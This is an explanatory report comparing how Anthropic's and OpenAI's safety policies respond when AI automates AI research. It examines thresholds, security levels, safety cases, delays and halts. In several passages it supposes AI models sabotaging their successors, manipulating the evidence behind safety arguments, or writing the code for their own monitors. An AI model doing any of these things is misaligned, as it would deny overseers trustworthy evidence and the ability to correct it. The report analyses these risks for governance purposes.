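# What AI companies must do when AI automates AI research, and whether it buys time to respond

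## What are research automation thresholds, and what counts as response time?

A research automation threshold is a level of AI ability to do AI research, or to speed it up, at which a company has promised to take specified actions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, have each published such thresholds as part of a safety policy. Anthropic's policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. These policies also cover other dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

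METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies' research thresholds range from a model that serves every researcher as a capable mid-career assistant to one that does all of the research itself. When a model reaches a threshold, the company may have to protect it better against theft, argue in writing that it is safe enough to use, monitor it, or pause work.

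### The development loop

The development loop is the cycle in which AI models help build the next, more capable models. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, he argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

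Today, an AI model can help with any step of improving a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists these steps: researchers design a change, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge what works into the main training run.

OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. Staff then used those early versions to improve the training of later ones. OpenAI had not yet released the early versions when they helped with this work.

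OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. (An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer.) Before June, there were still fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. People still set priorities and decided what to scale up. Over the previous six months, they had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

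Hours and lines of code are poor measures of progress, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Speeding up one step also tends to move the bottleneck elsewhere. At Anthropic, it moved to human review of the new code.

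A better measure is the speed multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress runs than a stated baseline. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an outside assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was working at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

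Salvaggio regards self-improving AI as a speculative idea attached to a commercial boom. That may prove right about Good's intelligence explosion, but it matters less for the thresholds. Several of them concern the speed of research, which can double while people are still involved.

### Why research ability counts as a danger

An AI model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous because someone might use the explanation. The ability to do AI research is dangerous less directly, because it brings forward the next model and whatever dangerous abilities that model has. METR describes the worry as capabilities, "including other capabilities of concern", growing faster than the ability to oversee and safeguard them. Amazon, for example, mentions in its policy that automated research could accelerate weapons and hacking. Meta has no separate research threshold and instead considers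 automated research when it evaluates its models for other dangers.

The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict progress in months that would take many years at the current rate. Safety tests take calendar time to design and run, so at that pace a company could still be testing one model when its successor arrives.

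Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare cases of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) in today's systems could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

Automating AI research could also reduce risk, because an automated researcher can do safety research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building one. Whether automation makes AI safer on balance depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, and OpenAI says it cannot assume that it will.

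### From threshold to obligation

The safety policies share a conditional structure. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to install them. The appeal is partly political, because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can sign the same commitment. It requires little of the doubters beyond testing.

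The company first sets a threshold, then assesses its models against it. The trigger is the company's determination that a model has crossed the threshold, and the obligations begin only after that.

The weakest part of a threshold is the test for whether a model has reached it. In the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, the threshold is a model that can coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal test would be to let novices try, but nobody can do that, so developers use easier substitutes such as biology exam questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but passing doesn't show that a model is close. Research automation thresholds have the same problem. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more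 subjective than we would like".

A company's obligations start when the company itself determines that a model has reached a threshold, so an outside opinion doesn't trigger them. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can compensate for unreliable tests by leaving a buffer, acting when the tests suggest that a threshold is near, before anyone is sure that a model has reached it.

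### Where an obligation can act

An obligation can take effect at four points: when the company stores a model's weights, when it releases the model, when its own staff use the model (internal deployment), and when it trains the next model. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, uses a similar division when it defines catastrophic risk as something that can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.

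**Storage.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. Protecting them determines who can copy the model, but it doesn't slow the research loop, because the company's own agents keep running on the protected copy. Some security rules also change how staff may run a model, as OpenAI's did in August 2026. Such rules slow research only because they restrict internal use.

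While a company delays a model's release to customers, its researchers can still use the model to build its successor. OpenAI was already using GPT‑5.3‑Codex to help with the model's own training before it had any customers, and Anthropic's chart of engineers' output marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. A delay might slow a company indirectly, since sales help pay for computing power, but that probably takes longer than a few weeks to matter.

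If a company's researchers lose internal access to the model, they can usually go back to an older one, so AI research there would likely return to its earlier pace.

Halting training directly delays the next model, unless the company moves the computing power to another model that would serve equally well.

Only obligations on internal use and training can therefore slow the loop much, and they are less common than other obligations. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment and eleven include security for model weights, but only eight set conditions for halting development. These counts are a rough guide, because a policy can treat some internal use as deployment.

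### Security levels and safety cases

Companies and their critics often describe weight protection using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security personnel and AI company staff, and defined five security levels by the attacker a system should be able to withstand.

| Security level | Attacker the system should be able to stop |
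|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

The top security level is very demanding because it must protect against attackers that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes as having state-level infrastructure and expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". How long a company needs to reach each level is a separate question.

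Model weights get so much attention because a thief who steals them avoids the expense of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can also use the model without restrictions or monitoring. If the model can automate research, the thief can use it to develop further models.

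Securing a model's weights does not by itself protect research know-how, and a model that automates research produces more of that know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas weights sit in a single file. Some of it can leak through a glimpse of a screen.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. So a case for letting a hundred supervised researchers use a model does not cover letting the model operate freely in a data centre. In its earlier policy, Anthropic called its version an affirmative case, which had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had mitigated them.

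The usefulness of a safety case depends on how well it is scrutinized, because a company that writes and approves its own can satisfy the obligation with a weak one. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained a section arguing that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed it and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, though the conclusion could still have been true.

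### Response time and lead time

Response time is the calendar time between a trigger and the arrival of a much more capable model. In that time, a company can install safeguards, researchers can study the model that crossed the threshold, and governments can act. Lead time is the calendar time a company needs to put a required safeguard in place. If lead time is longer than response time, the safeguard arrives after the model for which it is most needed, unless the company waits.

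One test for OpenAI's higher research threshold, in the wording METR reproduces, is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks. That implies a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. If a safeguard takes ten weeks to build, the company would finish it ten weeks before the next generation at the 2024 pace, but at the threshold pace two more generations would arrive before it was done.

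AI might also shorten some lead times, since agents can write security software, but it would do much less to speed up construction, hiring or legislation. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot make elections happen before the dates a constitution sets. A company can start early by using forecasts of its own models to plan which safeguards it will need and by when. The Carnegie Endowment counts this planning among the main benefits of if-then commitments.

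Delaying a model's release does not add response time if the company's researchers keep using the model in the meantime. If the delay is three months, the successor still arrives on its original date, so outsiders get three months less experience with the first model and no extra time before the next one.

### Slowing the loop or securing it

The companies' obligations may slow the development loop, or they may only secure it while it speeds up. If they slow it, a trigger should have visible effects, such as training runs that stop or start late, researchers who lose access to a model, or a longer gap before the next model. If they only secure it, companies guard the weights better, monitor more and produce more documents, but the next model arrives when it would have anyway.

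Securing automated AI research is useful even if it doesn't slow AI progress, because it makes theft harder and may catch a model that is sabotaging its successor. But governments and outside researchers who are counting on a threshold to give them months to prepare need it to slow progress as well.

The if-then form makes that a gamble, because a company has to wait only if its safeguards are not ready when the trigger is met. The better it prepares, the less it has to slow down, and a company with everything in place beforehand can follow its policy fully without pausing.

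## What must Anthropic do when its threshold is crossed?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December. Under this policy, Anthropic plans a good deal of security, monitoring and reporting work for its research automation threshold. It has to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

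### Two routes to the threshold

The threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, partly because that is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

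Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. This test is strict, since a model that could do nearly everything but still needed a few dozen people to choose the experiments would fail it.

The other way to cross the threshold is through acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate, and automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Faster progress from hiring people or buying chips doesn't count.

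Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together they give a 9-fold "effective scaleup", equivalent to running last year's algorithms with nine times the computing power. Because progress compounds, two normal years give a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. A company moving at double the rate therefore gets an 81-fold increase in a single year, rather than an 18-fold one.

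AI researchers may improve algorithms quickly, but they can't build chip factories much faster. Using the same numbers, if computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient within the year (81 ÷ 3) to reach the threshold. That is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. Researchers' productivity might have to rise by even more, since doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress, after readers noted that its wording could also refer to productivity.

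Progress has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back up. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed, because models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic made this explicit in July, explaining that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has been hard to put into a testable form.

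The choice makes sense for protecting response time, because if models keep arriving at their usual intervals, nobody has lost any time to prepare. It makes less sense for preventing theft, because a model that does half of a company's research is worth stealing even if the company isn't speeding up overall.

The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic relied on expectation on 10 November 2026, when it said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on future models and its overall rate of progress, and added that it was still "evaluating the implications".

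### Anthropic's own plan and its advice to the industry

Anthropic has two lists of safeguards for when the threshold is crossed. One covers what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and the other covers what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Both lists cover jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find jailbreaks and similar weaknesses.

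| Concern | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Fund and complete ambitious research projects on security | A strong argument that theft won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backs the thieves; probably security near SL4 |
| Misuse by customers | Red-team well enough to find more jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them | A strong argument that even state-backed users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
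| Insiders | Log all critical AI development and search the logs with AI | Controls that hold even against the chief executive and the most privileged engineers |
| Misaligned models | Assess models' behaviour systematically | A strong argument that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |
| Scrutiny | Publish Risk Reports, with external review | Ideally, third parties who decide whether each developer's arguments are good enough |

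Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of activities, whereas the industry recommendations mostly concern results. On security, for example, Anthropic promises to complete projects that explore new ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, but it could complete them all and still fall short of SL4. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

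The recommendation on misaligned models is especially demanding because AI may be doing much of the research behind a company's safety argument by the time the company reaches the threshold. Anthropic therefore wants developers to consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

Little in Anthropic's own plan starts only when the threshold is crossed. The company explains in a footnote that the plan only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and related documents. Several are goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic can change these goals, though it will try not to weaken any simply because it cannot meet them.

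Anthropic has been working through these goals on its own schedule. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the red-teaming goal on 6 October, five weeks before the filing in which it said it had met the threshold.

Two things do depend on the threshold: external review of Risk Reports becomes compulsory in some cases, and Anthropic's commitments to delay can apply. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the threshold. It is unclear whether any such models exist yet. The November determination was based on expectations, and Zinner reports that Anthropic doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, has met the threshold, but calls that assessment uncertain.

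### Where each duty acts

The security projects act on storage and red-teaming acts on release, so neither does much to slow the development loop.

Logging applies to internal deployment and training. To reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The AI would also look for training data and methods that conflict with the constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Logging slows research only if someone stops work to deal with what the search finds, and Anthropic doesn't specify when anyone must.

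Alignment assessments look for signs that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic plans to use interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings) and to test whether its auditing methods work. The results could affect decisions about training, internal deployment or release. Again, the policy has no pass mark that a model must reach before staff may use it.

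Risk Reports affect release and internal deployment, mainly by making information public. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all released models, plus internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

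If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of that determination. It can keep using the model in the meantime. In OpenAI's example for its own higher threshold, a generation's worth of improvement takes four weeks. At that pace, the model's successor could be ready before the analysis is due.

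Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's review process before internal deployment. This review could slow the loop because it happens before researchers get the model. The closest thing in the RSP, though, is one official's general duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions.

None of the five duties in Anthropic's plan requires it to stop training or to take a model away from its researchers. Only its commitments about competitors could require it to slow down.

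### When Anthropic must delay

These commitments are in Appendix A of the RSP. They cover both development and deployment, so they could slow the development loop directly.

Anthropic must delay if it is clearly in the lead and cannot show that its work is safe. The commitment applies when it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained.

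However, the commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its nearest competitor were a year behind, Anthropic would have to delay for at most a year, and probably less, because a lead stops being significant before it reaches zero. If the competitor were three months behind, the commitment might not apply at all. Anthropic doesn't define "soon".

Anthropic must also delay if all of its close competitors are more careful than it is. This commitment applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until it reduces risk at least as much as they do. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that argument.

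If a competitor adopts an individual safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match it, but does not necessarily promise to delay.

This leaves a large gap. If two competitors reached the threshold within weeks of Anthropic, and one of them had poor security, Anthropic wouldn't have to delay, because it wouldn't be clearly ahead and its competitors wouldn't all be careful. Yet this is arguably the most dangerous situation. Uncertainty also makes a required delay less likely, because both commitments require good evidence about other companies' unreleased models and internal safeguards. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the commitments apply.

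In other situations, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since announced such a voluntary slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the main measures. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build successors.

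Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment from teams that make models more capable, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

Unlike Anthropic's five planned duties, the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait can slow the loop directly, because the first delays training and the second delays internal deployment. But the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself had recommended, according to BNN Bloomberg. The RSP also doesn't require either measure. Amodei presents them as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", and version 3.4 was still the current policy two days after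 he announced them.

### Who decides

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, hold most of the power. They approve the report and make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it. They then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

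The Board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. If Anthropic judges that risk across the industry is high and relies partly on this argument, it must also explain how it compares with its competitors, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

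This approval requirement is probably the strongest internal check in the policy, because it applies when Anthropic wants to proceed despite serious danger. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether the marginal argument plays "a major role". So one of the two people who normally approve the report would also decide whether the Board and the Trust must approve it.

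The Trust can also request an external review of any Risk Report, and the choice of reviewers requires its approval. It has less say over the RSP, since the Board approves changes after consulting the Trust. So the Board can relax a requirement before it takes effect, as long as Anthropic publishes the revised RSP by the day the revision comes into force.

Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, with at most a few legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards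 having the review finished before the Board and the Trust consider the report.

Reviewers can criticise but can't block a model. They also depend on Anthropic for confidential information. When METR reviewed the August report, it agreed that Anthropic could redact non-public information from the text, but kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

### Why Anthropic won't promise to stop alone

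Until February 2026, the RSP committed Anthropic to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic says it changed this because of a collective action problem. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

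Anthropic used the same reasoning when it called for a coordinated pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* summarises the company's view that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. A useful pause would need several well-resourced companies to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it.

Some outsiders doubted that Anthropic meant this. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The pretraining delay is some evidence against Giansiracusa's view, as is Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he argued that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that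 work on the risks can keep up.

But the delay also weakens Anthropic's case for promising so little. The collective-action argument is strongest against a long or open-ended pause. Anthropic evidently decided it could delay for six weeks without waiting for its competitors to do the same, so it could perhaps have written a short, fixed delay into the RSP. The best reply is that a promise would bind the company even when a careless competitor was only days behind, whereas a voluntary delay lets it choose when to wait.

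Amodei also believes that Anthropic does more good near the front. He says other companies copy responsible practices because recruits, customers and journalists care about them, and he calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

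Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but thinks the trade is bad. He argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and that even its best safety practices are badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If that is right, Anthropic could slow down and keep some of its influence. The disagreement depends largely on how much Anthropic speeds up its competitors and how much safer it makes them. Amodei's evidence for the effect on safety is mostly his own experience of hiring.

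*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable to the new policy. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It also values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for their transparency, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They could then copy Anthropic's retreat as readily as its good practices, which would reverse the Race to the Top.

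This kind of honesty leaves anyone who was relying on the old commitments worse off. If a careless competitor were close behind, Anthropic could now cross its threshold with security below SL4, keep training at full speed and still comply with its policy.

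## What must OpenAI do when its thresholds are crossed?

OpenAI has two research automation thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must meet security requirements. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's commitments to delay, this requirement doesn't lapse just because a competitor is close behind.

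Both thresholds come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had concluded the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

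The definitions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 still apply, because OpenAI had not published a new version by early December. It released GPT-6 Astra under the April 2025 version in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and release, but OpenAI didn't present it as a replacement for the framework.

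### What High requires

A model reaches the High threshold when it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model can meet this threshold even if people still choose the projects and check the results.

OpenAI treats High mainly as a time to prepare. It expects Critical to demand large investments in safety research, operations and security, and wants to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. But it doesn't define significant progress, and it doesn't commit to any particular action if it falls short. The only requirement it lists for High self-improvement is security. Its other two categories of dangerous capability require more:

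| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external release | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

A general rule elsewhere in the framework might add to this. If a covered system reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deploying it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeats the rule without exempting any category. Deployment can include internal deployment, since the framework covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. So a powerful research agent might need safeguards before staff could use it. However, the risk that OpenAI associates with High self-improvement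 is that the company will be unprepared for Critical, and it is hard to see how safeguards on a model would reduce that risk.

OpenAI also lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response when a model reaches High or Critical in any category. The report would explain why a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, for example because monitoring would catch it or it lacked the necessary access. But the requirement appears under a separate heading about models that can carry out long attacks without human direction. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds it unclear whether a model must have that ability before OpenAI has to write the report. He concludes that only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment.

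High self-improvement capability therefore certainly requires security controls and arguably requires a misalignment report. Stein-Perlman tentatively wishes that it also required safeguards against misalignment in internal deployment. That would make sense, because a research assistant may write the code for training its successor or for the system meant to monitor its own misbehaviour.

The cybersecurity category probably closes much of this gap in practice. A model good enough at programming to speed up research is likely to be good at hacking too, so OpenAI would have to guard against misalignment anyway under that category. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in February 2026 the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

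The same overlap makes the security requirement less significant. OpenAI has one set of High security controls for all three categories. These include encryption, strict limits on who can access a model, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. A model that is already High in cybersecurity must have these controls, so reaching High in self-improvement requires no additional ones.

How much protection the controls provide is also unclear. Stein-Perlman observes that they are mostly general principles, such as giving employees only the access they need. OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers they should stop, so it's unclear which of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, they would meet. Extra approvals might inconvenience researchers, but none of the controls requires OpenAI to slow its research.

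### The two indicators for Critical

OpenAI describes a model at the Critical threshold as "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". It gives two indicators, and meeting either one is enough to reach the threshold.

The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which would exist before its discoveries had time to produce better models. OpenAI provides no test for it. For example, OpenAI doesn't specify whether an agent would count if it designed experiments better than any human but was worse at choosing which questions to study.

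The lagging indicator is the fivefold acceleration described above. OpenAI describes this as a "generational model improvement", such as the step from its o1 reasoning model to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". The model must also keep up this pace "sustainably for several months", so much of the acceleration happens before the indicator is met.

The 2026 essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates how much progress OpenAI would make before the halt clause applied. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the 2024 rate would amount to 6 × 5 = 30 months at that year's pace, which the essay rounds to about three years. In generations, the unit OpenAI uses, that is six and a half in 26 weeks, at four weeks each, compared with 1.3 at the 2024 pace. If "several" means three months, OpenAI would still make 15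 months of progress, or just over three generations.

This calculation assumes that research jumps straight from its 2024 pace to five times that pace and stays there. A gradual rise would add more progress. If OpenAI first spent six months averaging three times the 2024 pace, it would gain another 18 months of progress. Together with the 30 months, that makes four years of progress in one year before the lagging indicator required a halt.

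The calculation shows when OpenAI must act, but the company could act sooner. The leading indicator might come first. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, and promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. It acted early in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. More than three weeks later, it concluded that the model had.

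OpenAI can act on a suspicion more easily in cybersecurity, because testers can give a model a well-protected target and see whether it breaks in. The lagging indicator for research can't be met until the several months have passed, so before then OpenAI can always rule out that the model has met it.

The essay contrasts OpenAI's trigger, a fivefold acceleration, with Anthropic's, a twofold acceleration. Anthropic's should therefore be reached much earlier, but OpenAI's carries a stronger obligation.

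### Measuring a fivefold acceleration

The essay also argues that nobody could measure either indicator reliably. Calendar time is easy to measure, but OpenAI doesn't define a generation or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. If it released small updates every few weeks, it could argue that none of them was a full generation.

Even the best-studied trends are uncertain. The essay cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, of how quickly pretraining algorithms become more efficient. The estimate ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a threefold difference. A lasting fivefold acceleration would probably still be noticeable, but with this much uncertainty, people could argue for months about whether it had reached fivefold.

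As a replacement, the essay suggests a halt when a model's "time horizon", as measured by METR, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The number is somewhat arbitrary, as the essay says, but an outsider could check whether a model had passed it. The test would be expensive because it would require tasks that take people months.

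The essay proposes that an independent body make the determination. It notes that in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators, while biology and cybersecurity each had several.

OpenAI has since allowed more outside evaluation. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have begun evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This answers part of the objection, because outsiders may find weaknesses in the safeguards that crossing a threshold requires. But under the framework, OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

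### What ends the halt

Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, the clause would let OpenAI resume development as soon as it had specified the safeguards, even if they would take months to build. If OpenAI specified them in advance, it might never have to halt.

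The framework contains no such standard. Its appendix describes possible safeguards only for High, and Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it in cybersecurity before OpenAI had published an update.

The reading most favourable to OpenAI combines the halt clause with another rule, which requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk during the development of any Critical system, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI would then have to stop, decide what its safeguards must achieve, and resume only once they achieved it. This reading is more plausible than the literal one, which would leave the rule about development with little purpose. It also fits OpenAI's conduct in August 2026, when the company restarted its largest reinforcement-learning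 run (training in which a model learns from rewards) only after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

But OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in the meantime, so it evidently didn't take "halt further development" to mean that all development must stop. The framework doesn't specify how much a halt must cover, which would matter even more for self-improvement. If the halt covered only the model that had reached Critical, OpenAI could stop training that model and use it to develop a successor, and the development loop would continue. To stop the loop, OpenAI would have to halt development of the successor too, or cut off researchers' access to the model.

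OpenAI's treatment of Astra suggests that Critical safeguards could affect internal deployment. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. Similar rules for a model that automates research would delay its contribution to the next model at least until it passed the tests.

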